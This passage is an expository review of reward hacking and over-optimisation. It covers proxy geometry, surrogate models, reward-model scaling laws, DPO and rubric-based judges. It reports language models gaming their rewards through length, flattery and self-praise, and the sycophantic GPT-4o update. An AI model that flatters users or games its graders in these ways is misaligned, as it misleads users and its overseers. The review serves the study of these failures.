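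Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that are excellent but score badly on the proxy, and an optimiser is unlikely to find those. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes would probably not solve climate change, so it matters little that its reward does not include the climate. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true value below that of the policy the designer started with. Whether that happens depends on the path the optimiser takes, which the inversion theorems do not account for.

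### When the search meets a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes that path geometrically. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the policies that never randomise. The true reward and the proxy are each a direction in this space, and a policy's value under either one is how far it lies in that direction. An optimiser that always climbs the proxy as steeply as possible moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true value.

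The same thing can happen on a flat map. Let the true value of a place be its distance north of the start, and its proxy value be its distance north plus its distance east. A walker who follows the proxy heads north-east. After going 2 km north and 2 km east, he meets a fence that runs 1 km south for every 2 km it runs east. Following it eastward still raises the proxy, so he continues to the corner of the field, 8 km east and 1 km south of the start. His proxy score rises from 0 at the start to 4 at the fence and 7 at the corner, while his true score goes from 0 to 2 to −1.

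The outcome depends on the angle between the two directions, which is 45° here. If the proxy pointed less than about 27° from north, the walker would turn the other way at the fence, and his true score would keep rising. A slightly worse proxy can therefore make his true score rise and then fall, instead of rising steadily. If the angle exceeded 90°, his true score would fall from the first step.

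*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example of two ways the true reward can fall when the output with the highest proxy score is chosen from n outputs. With a proxy that overrated bad outputs that were initially rare, the true reward rose to about 0.68, then fell towards 0.10 as n increased. With another proxy, whose largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start.

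To see how often reversals occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each they drew two random reward functions and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true value rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that reversals can be common without any adversary, noise or unusual environment. The figure doesn't estimate how often reversals happen in real projects, because it counts drops of any size and people don't choose rewards at random.

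The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. The walker gains 1.41 points per kilometre on open ground and 0.45 along the fence. With θ at 45°, the threshold is 1 point per kilometre, so he should stop at the fence. In the experiments, the rule prevented every reversal but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops the optimiser early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. The rule also requires a reliable value for θ, because the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger.

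### When the proxy leaves something out

The fence in that example could have run either way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which complete optimisation always pushes in a harmful direction. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as health or wealth, and make four assumptions:

- True utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with each of the attributes it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
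- Every attribute uses up a shared resource, so that lowering one makes room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimiser eventually raises the proxy as far as the resource allows.

If the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

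Their example is a website that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, giving a total utility of 18.8, and none can fall below zero. As the site shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

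A second theorem gives conditions under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility down to any level. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a *compact* set, meaning one that is closed and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attributes may not be able to fall far enough. In his example, utility is happiness plus beauty, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 for happiness x and beauty y, and neither can fall below zero. Maximising happiness alone leads to a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss of 1.75 if both start at 3 but a gain of 0.25 if both start at 2, although the condition holds in both cases. It is too strong because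 it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, even though an optimiser can still sacrifice all beauty for happiness under such a function.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Under this condition, complete optimisation ends in a state worse than the start. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the earlier theorem already shows that the attribute will reach its minimum. Designers can still use it by asking whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss no other gain could make up for.

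He also compares the proxy with both the best achievable result and doing nothing. From either start, maximising happiness gives 2.4 less utility than the best achievable, which is about 6.64. If measuring beauty would reduce utility by less than 2.4, it is better to measure it and optimise the true objective than to use the proxy. Using the proxy is worse than doing nothing only from the better start.

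The assumption about resources is the most doubtful part of the model. Neglecting a factory's machines saves money at first, but output falls when they break down, so even a manager who cares only about output has a reason to maintain them. An omitted attribute that supports the proxy in this way won't fall to its minimum. The results also concern only the end of the process, so they don't show how soon the harm begins. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to proxies that cover all the attributes human values do, and finds conditions under which some are still catastrophic.

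Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly revising the proxy as a remedy. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes whose changes currently matter most and least to utility, and the optimiser holds the rest fixed. Neth objects that the designer would then have to measure each attribute and its effect on utility, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

### How much a designer would have to specify

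In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask instead how much information a proxy must contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimises it. In their model, the designer cares only about outcomes, and the agent knows exactly how its environment works. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about what the designer wants.

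They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two values, the "contemporary value" and the lower "primordial value". The contemporary value is the expected true reward from a humanoid robot with a randomly initialised control network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The primordial value is the expected true reward from a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward function. This robot would rearrange the world to suit that function, and almost any such arrangement would be far worse for people than the present one. Strictly, each value is the best result obtainable without information about the environment or the designer's wishes.

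Marklund and colleagues argue that under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large number of bits. As a simplified version, suppose that maximising any reward chosen in ignorance has a probability of at most p of ending acceptably. There are 2ᵏ possible messages of k bits, so a proxy built from one of them succeeds with a probability of at most 2ᵏ × p. A developer who collects 100,000 choices between pairs of outputs obtains at most 100,000 bits, so this count guarantees probable failure only if p is smaller than 2 to the power of −100,000. p could be that small, because an outcome in the model can be a whole history of observations, and a single black-and-white image of 400 by 400 pixels has 2 to the power of 160,000 possible values. But many histories may be equally acceptable, and nobody knows p for a realistic case.

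The authors also argue that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In their model, as on the walker's map, the harm comes from pursuing the proxy too effectively.

The assumption that the proxy is independent of the environment, given the true reward, is easier to question. It means that the designer cannot adapt the proxy to the loopholes in a particular environment, but developers often do so by watching an agent exploit a loophole and then changing the reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking were benign and that designers could typically fix the objective. Their argument is strongest for an agent so capable that its first serious exploit leaves designers no chance to correct the reward.

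## Why search leaves the region where a fitted score is accurate

The theorems on value inversions apply to any imperfect proxy, wherever its errors are. When the proxy is a function fitted to data, it is easier to predict where the errors will be. Engineers who can run only a few hundred true evaluations, such as laboratory tests of molecules, often fit a function, called a *surrogate*, to the results and use it to score new candidates. Fitting makes the surrogate's average error small for designs like the tested ones. A search for the highest predicted score then moves towards designs unlike any of them, where no data limit the error, and selects those whose predicted scores are too high. The optimiser thus causes what statisticians call *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used to fit a model and the inputs it is later applied to.

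### A fertiliser trial

In an invented example, a field yields 40 sacks of grain without fertiliser, and a dose of x units gives

yield = 40 + 12x − x³

The best dose is 2 units, which gives 56 sacks. The farmer doesn't know this formula. She tries doses of 0, 0.5 and 1, and draws the quadratic curve that passes through the three harvests:

predicted yield = 40 + 12.5x − 1.5x²

Between 0 and 1, this curve is never wrong by more than 0.05 sacks. Its highest point, however, lies at a dose of 4.17.

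| Dose | Predicted yield | True yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| 4.17 | 66.0 | 17.7 |

The prediction exceeds the truth by x(x − 0.5)(x − 1), which is tiny near the tested doses and grows roughly as the cube of the dose far beyond them. A fourth trial at 0.75 would have matched the curve to within a twentieth of a sack, so the farmer would not have learned from it that the curve fails at high doses.

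She could have gained by leaving the tested range, since a dose of 2 beats every dose she tried, but she lost by following the curve further. She was also unlucky that the curve overrated large doses. If it had underrated them, she would have stopped too soon and only missed a better harvest. Luck matters less when there are many inputs to vary, because a search can usually find some direction in which the error raises the score.

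### Gradient ascent and adversarial examples

When the surrogate is a neural network, a common way to search it is gradient ascent. The program starts from a known design x₀, calculates how the predicted score f̂ would change with each input, and repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest direction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α∇f̂(xₜ)

An *adversarial example* is an input, often a photograph, altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers often use the same calculation to make one, holding the network's weights fixed and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the score of the wrong answer. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) draw this comparison in *Design-Bench*, writing that designs optimised against a learned model "fool" it into giving a high value.

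The attacker changes the picture too little to alter its true content, so the whole gain in score is error. A designer makes larger changes, hoping that some of the gain is real, but cannot tell from the surrogate how much is.

Small errors in many inputs can add up to a large one. Suppose a design has 10,000 inputs, each set to +1 or −1, and none of them affects the true score, but fitting has given each a spurious weight of 0.01 or −0.01. On a random design these weights mostly cancel, and the error is typically about 1. Gradient ascent sets every input to match the sign of its weight, which makes the error 100. Each input is still within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, so checking each input separately would find nothing wrong.

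### Why average accuracy is not enough

Engineers commonly judge a surrogate by R², the share of the variation in true scores that its predictions explain. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first. For example, suppose a million designs have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate is exact for all of them except the worst, which it scores at 1.01. Its R² is 0.99999, but it ranks the worst design first. A surrogate can also have a very low R² and rank the best design first, for instance if it overrates every design by the same large amount.

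Random checks tend to miss the errors that a search finds. A hundred random tests would probably have missed the simulator bug that affected one option in a thousand, but a search through 1,000 options would probably have picked an affected one. Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates on tasks where they knew every candidate's true score. In the worst condition, the rank correlation between a surrogate's R² and the true value lost by trusting its choice was only 0.33.

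A better surrogate would have avoided those losses, but some problems can't be solved by any method that has only samples. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of this by Balkanski and his co-authors. One proof concerns a class of bowl-shaped (convex) functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions with small average error from a moderate number of samples, and an optimiser that can query the true function finds the minimum efficiently. Yet no algorithm given only a moderate number of samples can guarantee a result within much less than 0.5 of the minimum. The samples show the function's value almost everywhere but leave out details that determine where the minimum lies.

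Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several kinds of problem, a surrogate need only be accurate at the points the optimiser visits, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. For gradient descent on a convex function, it needs accurate slopes along the path. But the path depends on the function the designer is trying to learn, so the designer does not know beforehand where to collect the data.

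### Offline design benchmarks

In *offline optimisation*, a program must propose designs using only a fixed set of past evaluations. Trabucco and colleagues built the Design-Bench benchmark to compare methods for this. Its eight tasks include designing DNA sequences that bind a protein, superconducting materials and the body shapes of simulated robots. For the simplest method, they fitted a neural network to the data, then took 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of the 128 best designs in the data to increase its predicted score. They recorded the highest true score among the 128 resulting designs, averaged over eight runs.

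| Task | Best design in the data | Best after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| DNA binding, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.000 | 1.035 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 |
| D'Kitty robot shape | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Drug activity | 0.605 | 0.307 |
| Ant robot shape | 0.565 | 0.293 |

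On Ant, the search started from the best known shapes, but after 200 steps even the best of the 128 resulting shapes was worse than the best starting shape. The drug result was similar in direction but varied widely between runs. A surrogate trained to give pessimistic scores away from the data reached 0.944 on Ant, so the data contained enough information to improve the design.

The gains at the top of the table show why designers search beyond the data. Trabucco and colleagues give the example of a score equal to −x² − y², where some past designs have a good x and others a good y. If a surrogate has learned both terms, a search using it can combine a good x with a good y to produce a design better than any in the data. The search was also unusually safe in the shorter DNA task, because the data held about half of all possible sequences.

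Earlier papers had reported poor results for plain gradient ascent. Trabucco and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs and scores made it competitive with more elaborate methods on four of the eight tasks, although it remained sensitive to the number of steps. They scored each method by the best of its 128 designs, which is generous because someone who could build only one would usually do worse. For the drug and superconductor tasks, the "true" score came from a fitted model, whose errors could raise or lower the results.

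Recent papers still describe the same weakness. *ROOT* (2025) names erratic predictions on unfamiliar inputs as the main problem with fitting a surrogate and then optimising it. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that the true average can fall while the predicted average keeps rising. Many newer methods learn from sequences of improving designs instead of simply maximising the surrogate's score. Qian and colleagues' own method of this kind had the best average rank (3.1) among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, so no method came first on every task.

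### Molecule generators and control classifiers

It is harder to show that a search has exploited a surrogate when nobody can measure the true score. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, looked for signs of this in programs that design drug molecules. They took public data on molecules tested against three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. Each set was small, with 667 to 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active. They split each set in half and trained three classifiers:

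- The *optimisation classifier* learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
- The *model control* learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The *data control* learned from the other half.

All three classifiers were random forests, collections of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. Three generators then searched for high-scoring molecules: a genetic algorithm, a language model that writes molecules as text, and a particle swarm. The control scores lagged well behind the optimisation score and sometimes fell, whereas all three should have risen together if the molecules were really active. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the gap was larger for the data control. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators had exploited quirks of one classifier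 and its training data.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the gap and then looked for it without running a generator. They set aside a tenth of the real molecules, added close chemical variants, and scored them all. For the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the two classifiers trained on different halves of the data already differed by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimisation classifier and below 0.2 on the data control. During the searches, the control scores fell no lower than expected from these existing differences.

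The original gap is weak evidence of distribution shift, because selecting ordinary molecules by one noisy score produces a similar gap, for the same reason that the best-scoring project is usually overrated.

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. But they also changed the molecules the generators started from. Renz and colleagues had drawn theirs at random from a large chemical database, while Langevin and colleagues used the molecules they had set aside, which probably kept the search closer to the training data. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Some of the generated molecules were also of poor chemical quality, even though all three classifiers gave them high scores. All three classifiers used the same 1,024-bit summary of each molecule, so comparing their scores cannot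 reveal an error they share.

*PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) uses a random forest to help choose which generated molecules to keep, and a separate model, MiniMol, to score them for the published results. A molecule that scores well only because of an error specific to the forest should score poorly on MiniMol. But both models learned from the same small sets of molecules, so gaps in those data could cause errors in both.

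### Too little data or the wrong kind of model

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, divide the overestimate into two parts. Let f̂ be the surrogate fitted to N molecules, f∞ the one that the same method would produce from unlimited data of the same kind, and f the truth. Averaged over the molecules that the generator produces,

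f̂ − f = (f̂ − f∞) + (f∞ − f)

The first part comes from too little data, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N once N is reasonably large. The second part, called misspecification, remains no matter how much data of that kind the designer collects. It occurs when no function the method can fit matches the truth, and it tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the data.

To measure both parts, Kajino and colleagues treated the predictions of an existing model of drug activity as the true scores. They fitted surrogates to between 64 and 8,192 molecules and approximated f∞ with a surrogate fitted to 100,000. At 128 molecules, misspecification contributed about twice as much to the overestimate as the shortage of data did. Optimising the surrogate still helped, because the generator's molecules had a true score of about 6.8, compared with 5.8 for random ones.

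A second classifier is an unreliable check for the same reasons. This control classifier also learns from limited data, and its error is of the same order as the error it is meant to detect. Some of the gap that Renz and colleagues found may therefore have come from the controls.

The farmer's error was misspecification. Even with unlimited trials spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting quadratic would recommend a dose of 4.2 and predict 66.4 sacks, but that dose would yield only 16.3, slightly worse than before. A cubic can represent the truth exactly, so she could instead fit one to trials at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If she measured each harvest perfectly, she would find the best dose. But if her measurements had independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.1 sacks, the prediction at a dose of 4 would have a standard deviation of about 85 sacks. More trials would reduce this error,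 but slowly. She would need 10,000 at each of the four doses to bring it down to 0.85 sacks.

A large neural network can represent almost any curve, which removes most of the misspecification within the tested range. But many different curves would fit the trials equally well and predict different results for a dose of 4. More trials between 0 and 1 would not show which curve is right, so the farmer would need at least a few trials at higher doses.

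## Over-optimisation of learned reward models

A reward model is a fitted score, like the farmer's yield curve, but it takes texts as inputs and is fitted to people's choices between them. The true objective is what people would think of an answer after careful thought, but asking them about every answer a language model writes during training would be far too slow.

### From comparisons to a score

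People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a mark. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The reward model itself is a language model that outputs one number instead of a next word. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

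loss = −log Pr(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

over all the recorded choices. If the model gives the chosen answer a lead of 3 points, the loss is 0.05. If it gives that lead to the rejected answer, the loss is 3.05.

Developers can then optimise the score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, which leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's weights so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

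For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Picking the best of n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the picked answers, and log u averages −1/n for them, so if there are no ties

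KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, because having people rate answers at many levels of optimisation would be expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

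The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d = √KL and the original model's average gold score set to zero, the following curves fitted the results:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score R | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
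| KL at which all the gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The expression α/(2β) in an appendix to the paper is the distance at which the gold score peaks, although the appendix labels it as the maximum score. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold when d is very small.

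Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The whole gain would disappear only at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million, and best-of-n sampling becomes impractical long before that. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, and in the experiments its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

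KL divergence is a useful measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

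The best-of-n formula passed a genuine test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also varied the sizes of the models and the amount of data:

- With larger proxies, β was smaller, so the gold score fell off less steeply.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times did not help, whereas four times as many comparisons did.
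- A language model of 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A larger language model thus did not exploit the proxy faster, though this comparison covered only two sizes.

If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

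### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. It starts from a mathematical fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ: the best possible policy π gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ), where π₀ is the original model. Solving for the score gives

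r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

DPO substitutes this expression for the reward model's output in the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt, leaving a loss for the language model itself.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as weaker penalties allowed more KL divergence. Under weak penalties, the largest models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.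 The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning curve from the 2022 experiment fitted the results well, but a best-of-n type of curve fitted them about equally well.

This probably happens because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two answers. A policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving each the same tiny probability and putting almost all the rest on the unjudged third answer.

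Average accuracy was again a poor guide. For DPO and SLiC, the share of comparisons that the implied score predicted correctly was almost unrelated to summary quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

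√min(log M, K)

They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The designer chooses which M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. A policy then sees the results and the prompt, and picks a relevant answer. Its gain is the expected reward of that answer minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

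gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit involving K follows from the KL divergence needed to raise the mean reward. The original policy chooses independently of the rewards, so the reward of its choice is normally distributed. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K).

The limit involving M comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. They give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

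To show that a policy can come close to these limits, the designer takes √(2M) answers and compares every pair of them once, which uses about M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. About p√(2M) of the answers are relevant to the prompt. The policy draws up to e^K of those at random and picks the highest-ranked. Its gain is then about

σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))})

If p stays fixed as M grows, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Random errors in the comparisons change the constants but not the form.

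Extra comparisons raise the ceiling only slightly because the logarithm grows slowly. If 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, the gain is at most 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and at most 4.7σ with 3 million.

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to set K in proportion to log(pM). If K is smaller, they miss some of the available improvement, and if it is larger, the comparisons can't support any further gain. Since nobody knows p for a real system, the rule is more useful for adjusting K than for choosing it initially. Ten times as many comparisons raise log(pM) by 2.3, which justifies increasing K by at most about 2.3 nats, or half that in the construction where every pair is compared.

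The theorem's limit stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which explains why the true reward would plateau but not why it would fall. In the construction that attains the bound, raising K cannot make the true reward fall, because the proxy gives each answer the average true reward implied by the comparisons. As with the shrunken scores discussed earlier, choosing by such a proxy yields as much on average as the proxy predicts, and a larger K only widens the choice. The warning that too large a K risks over-optimisation therefore depends on errors that real reward models make but this proxy does not.

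Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, √log M explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation across the settings tested, and log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

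These results are good evidence that gains grow roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence that they follow √log M specifically, because each fit used ten proxies and √log M is almost linear in log M over this range. Adding comparisons also meant adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the gains may reflect variety as much as quantity. The fits are to the peak's height, not its location, so they do not directly test the advice about K. Aouad and colleagues had not yet tested the law with human preferences or an actual training run, though they did check an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers.

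### Length, flattery and the GPT-4o update

Optimisation usually exaggerates features that accompany good answers in the data, of which length is the best documented. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted which answers a DPO-trained model had made more likely. This prediction was most accurate for the smallest model and under the tightest KL limits, which suggests that models with little capacity to change rely on the simplest available feature. Correcting for length during training did not remove the rise and fall, so the models were not exploiting length alone.

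*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length, flattery and self-praise as common exploits of language-model judges. Self-praise, in which an answer includes claims about its own high quality, probably works for the same reason as a confident tone, because the judge can see the assurance immediately but needs effort to check the facts.

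The best-known failure in a deployed product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed its system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

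OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably pushed the model further towards them. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

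Before release, standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the other results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked an answer at the time, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

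This case is less informative about the shape of the curve because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of quality at different levels of training. The rollback shows that the company judged the updated model worse than its predecessor, but not that less training on the same rewards would have produced a better model.

### Language models as judges

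Many developers now use a language model to judge answers. For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, they often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and reward the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. A rubric makes the proxy easier to inspect, but it can be incomplete, and the judge can still misapply it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to grade its answers. Three leading models from different companies then re-marked the answers with the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated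 the weighted share that all three re-markers rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the model therefore learned mostly how to get credit it didn't deserve. The judge's typical mistakes were to give credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or only touched on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

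Even accurate marking didn't guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the re-markers compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. The re-markers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91).

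About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised faults. The paper suggests that this is because required content is easy to list, whereas nobody can list every way an answer might be bloated, overconfident or subtly false. The rubrics neglected conciseness and accuracy, much as the website's proxy left out diversity and well-being. The evidence for the paper's explanation is only correlational, since nobody rewrote the rubrics and repeated the training.

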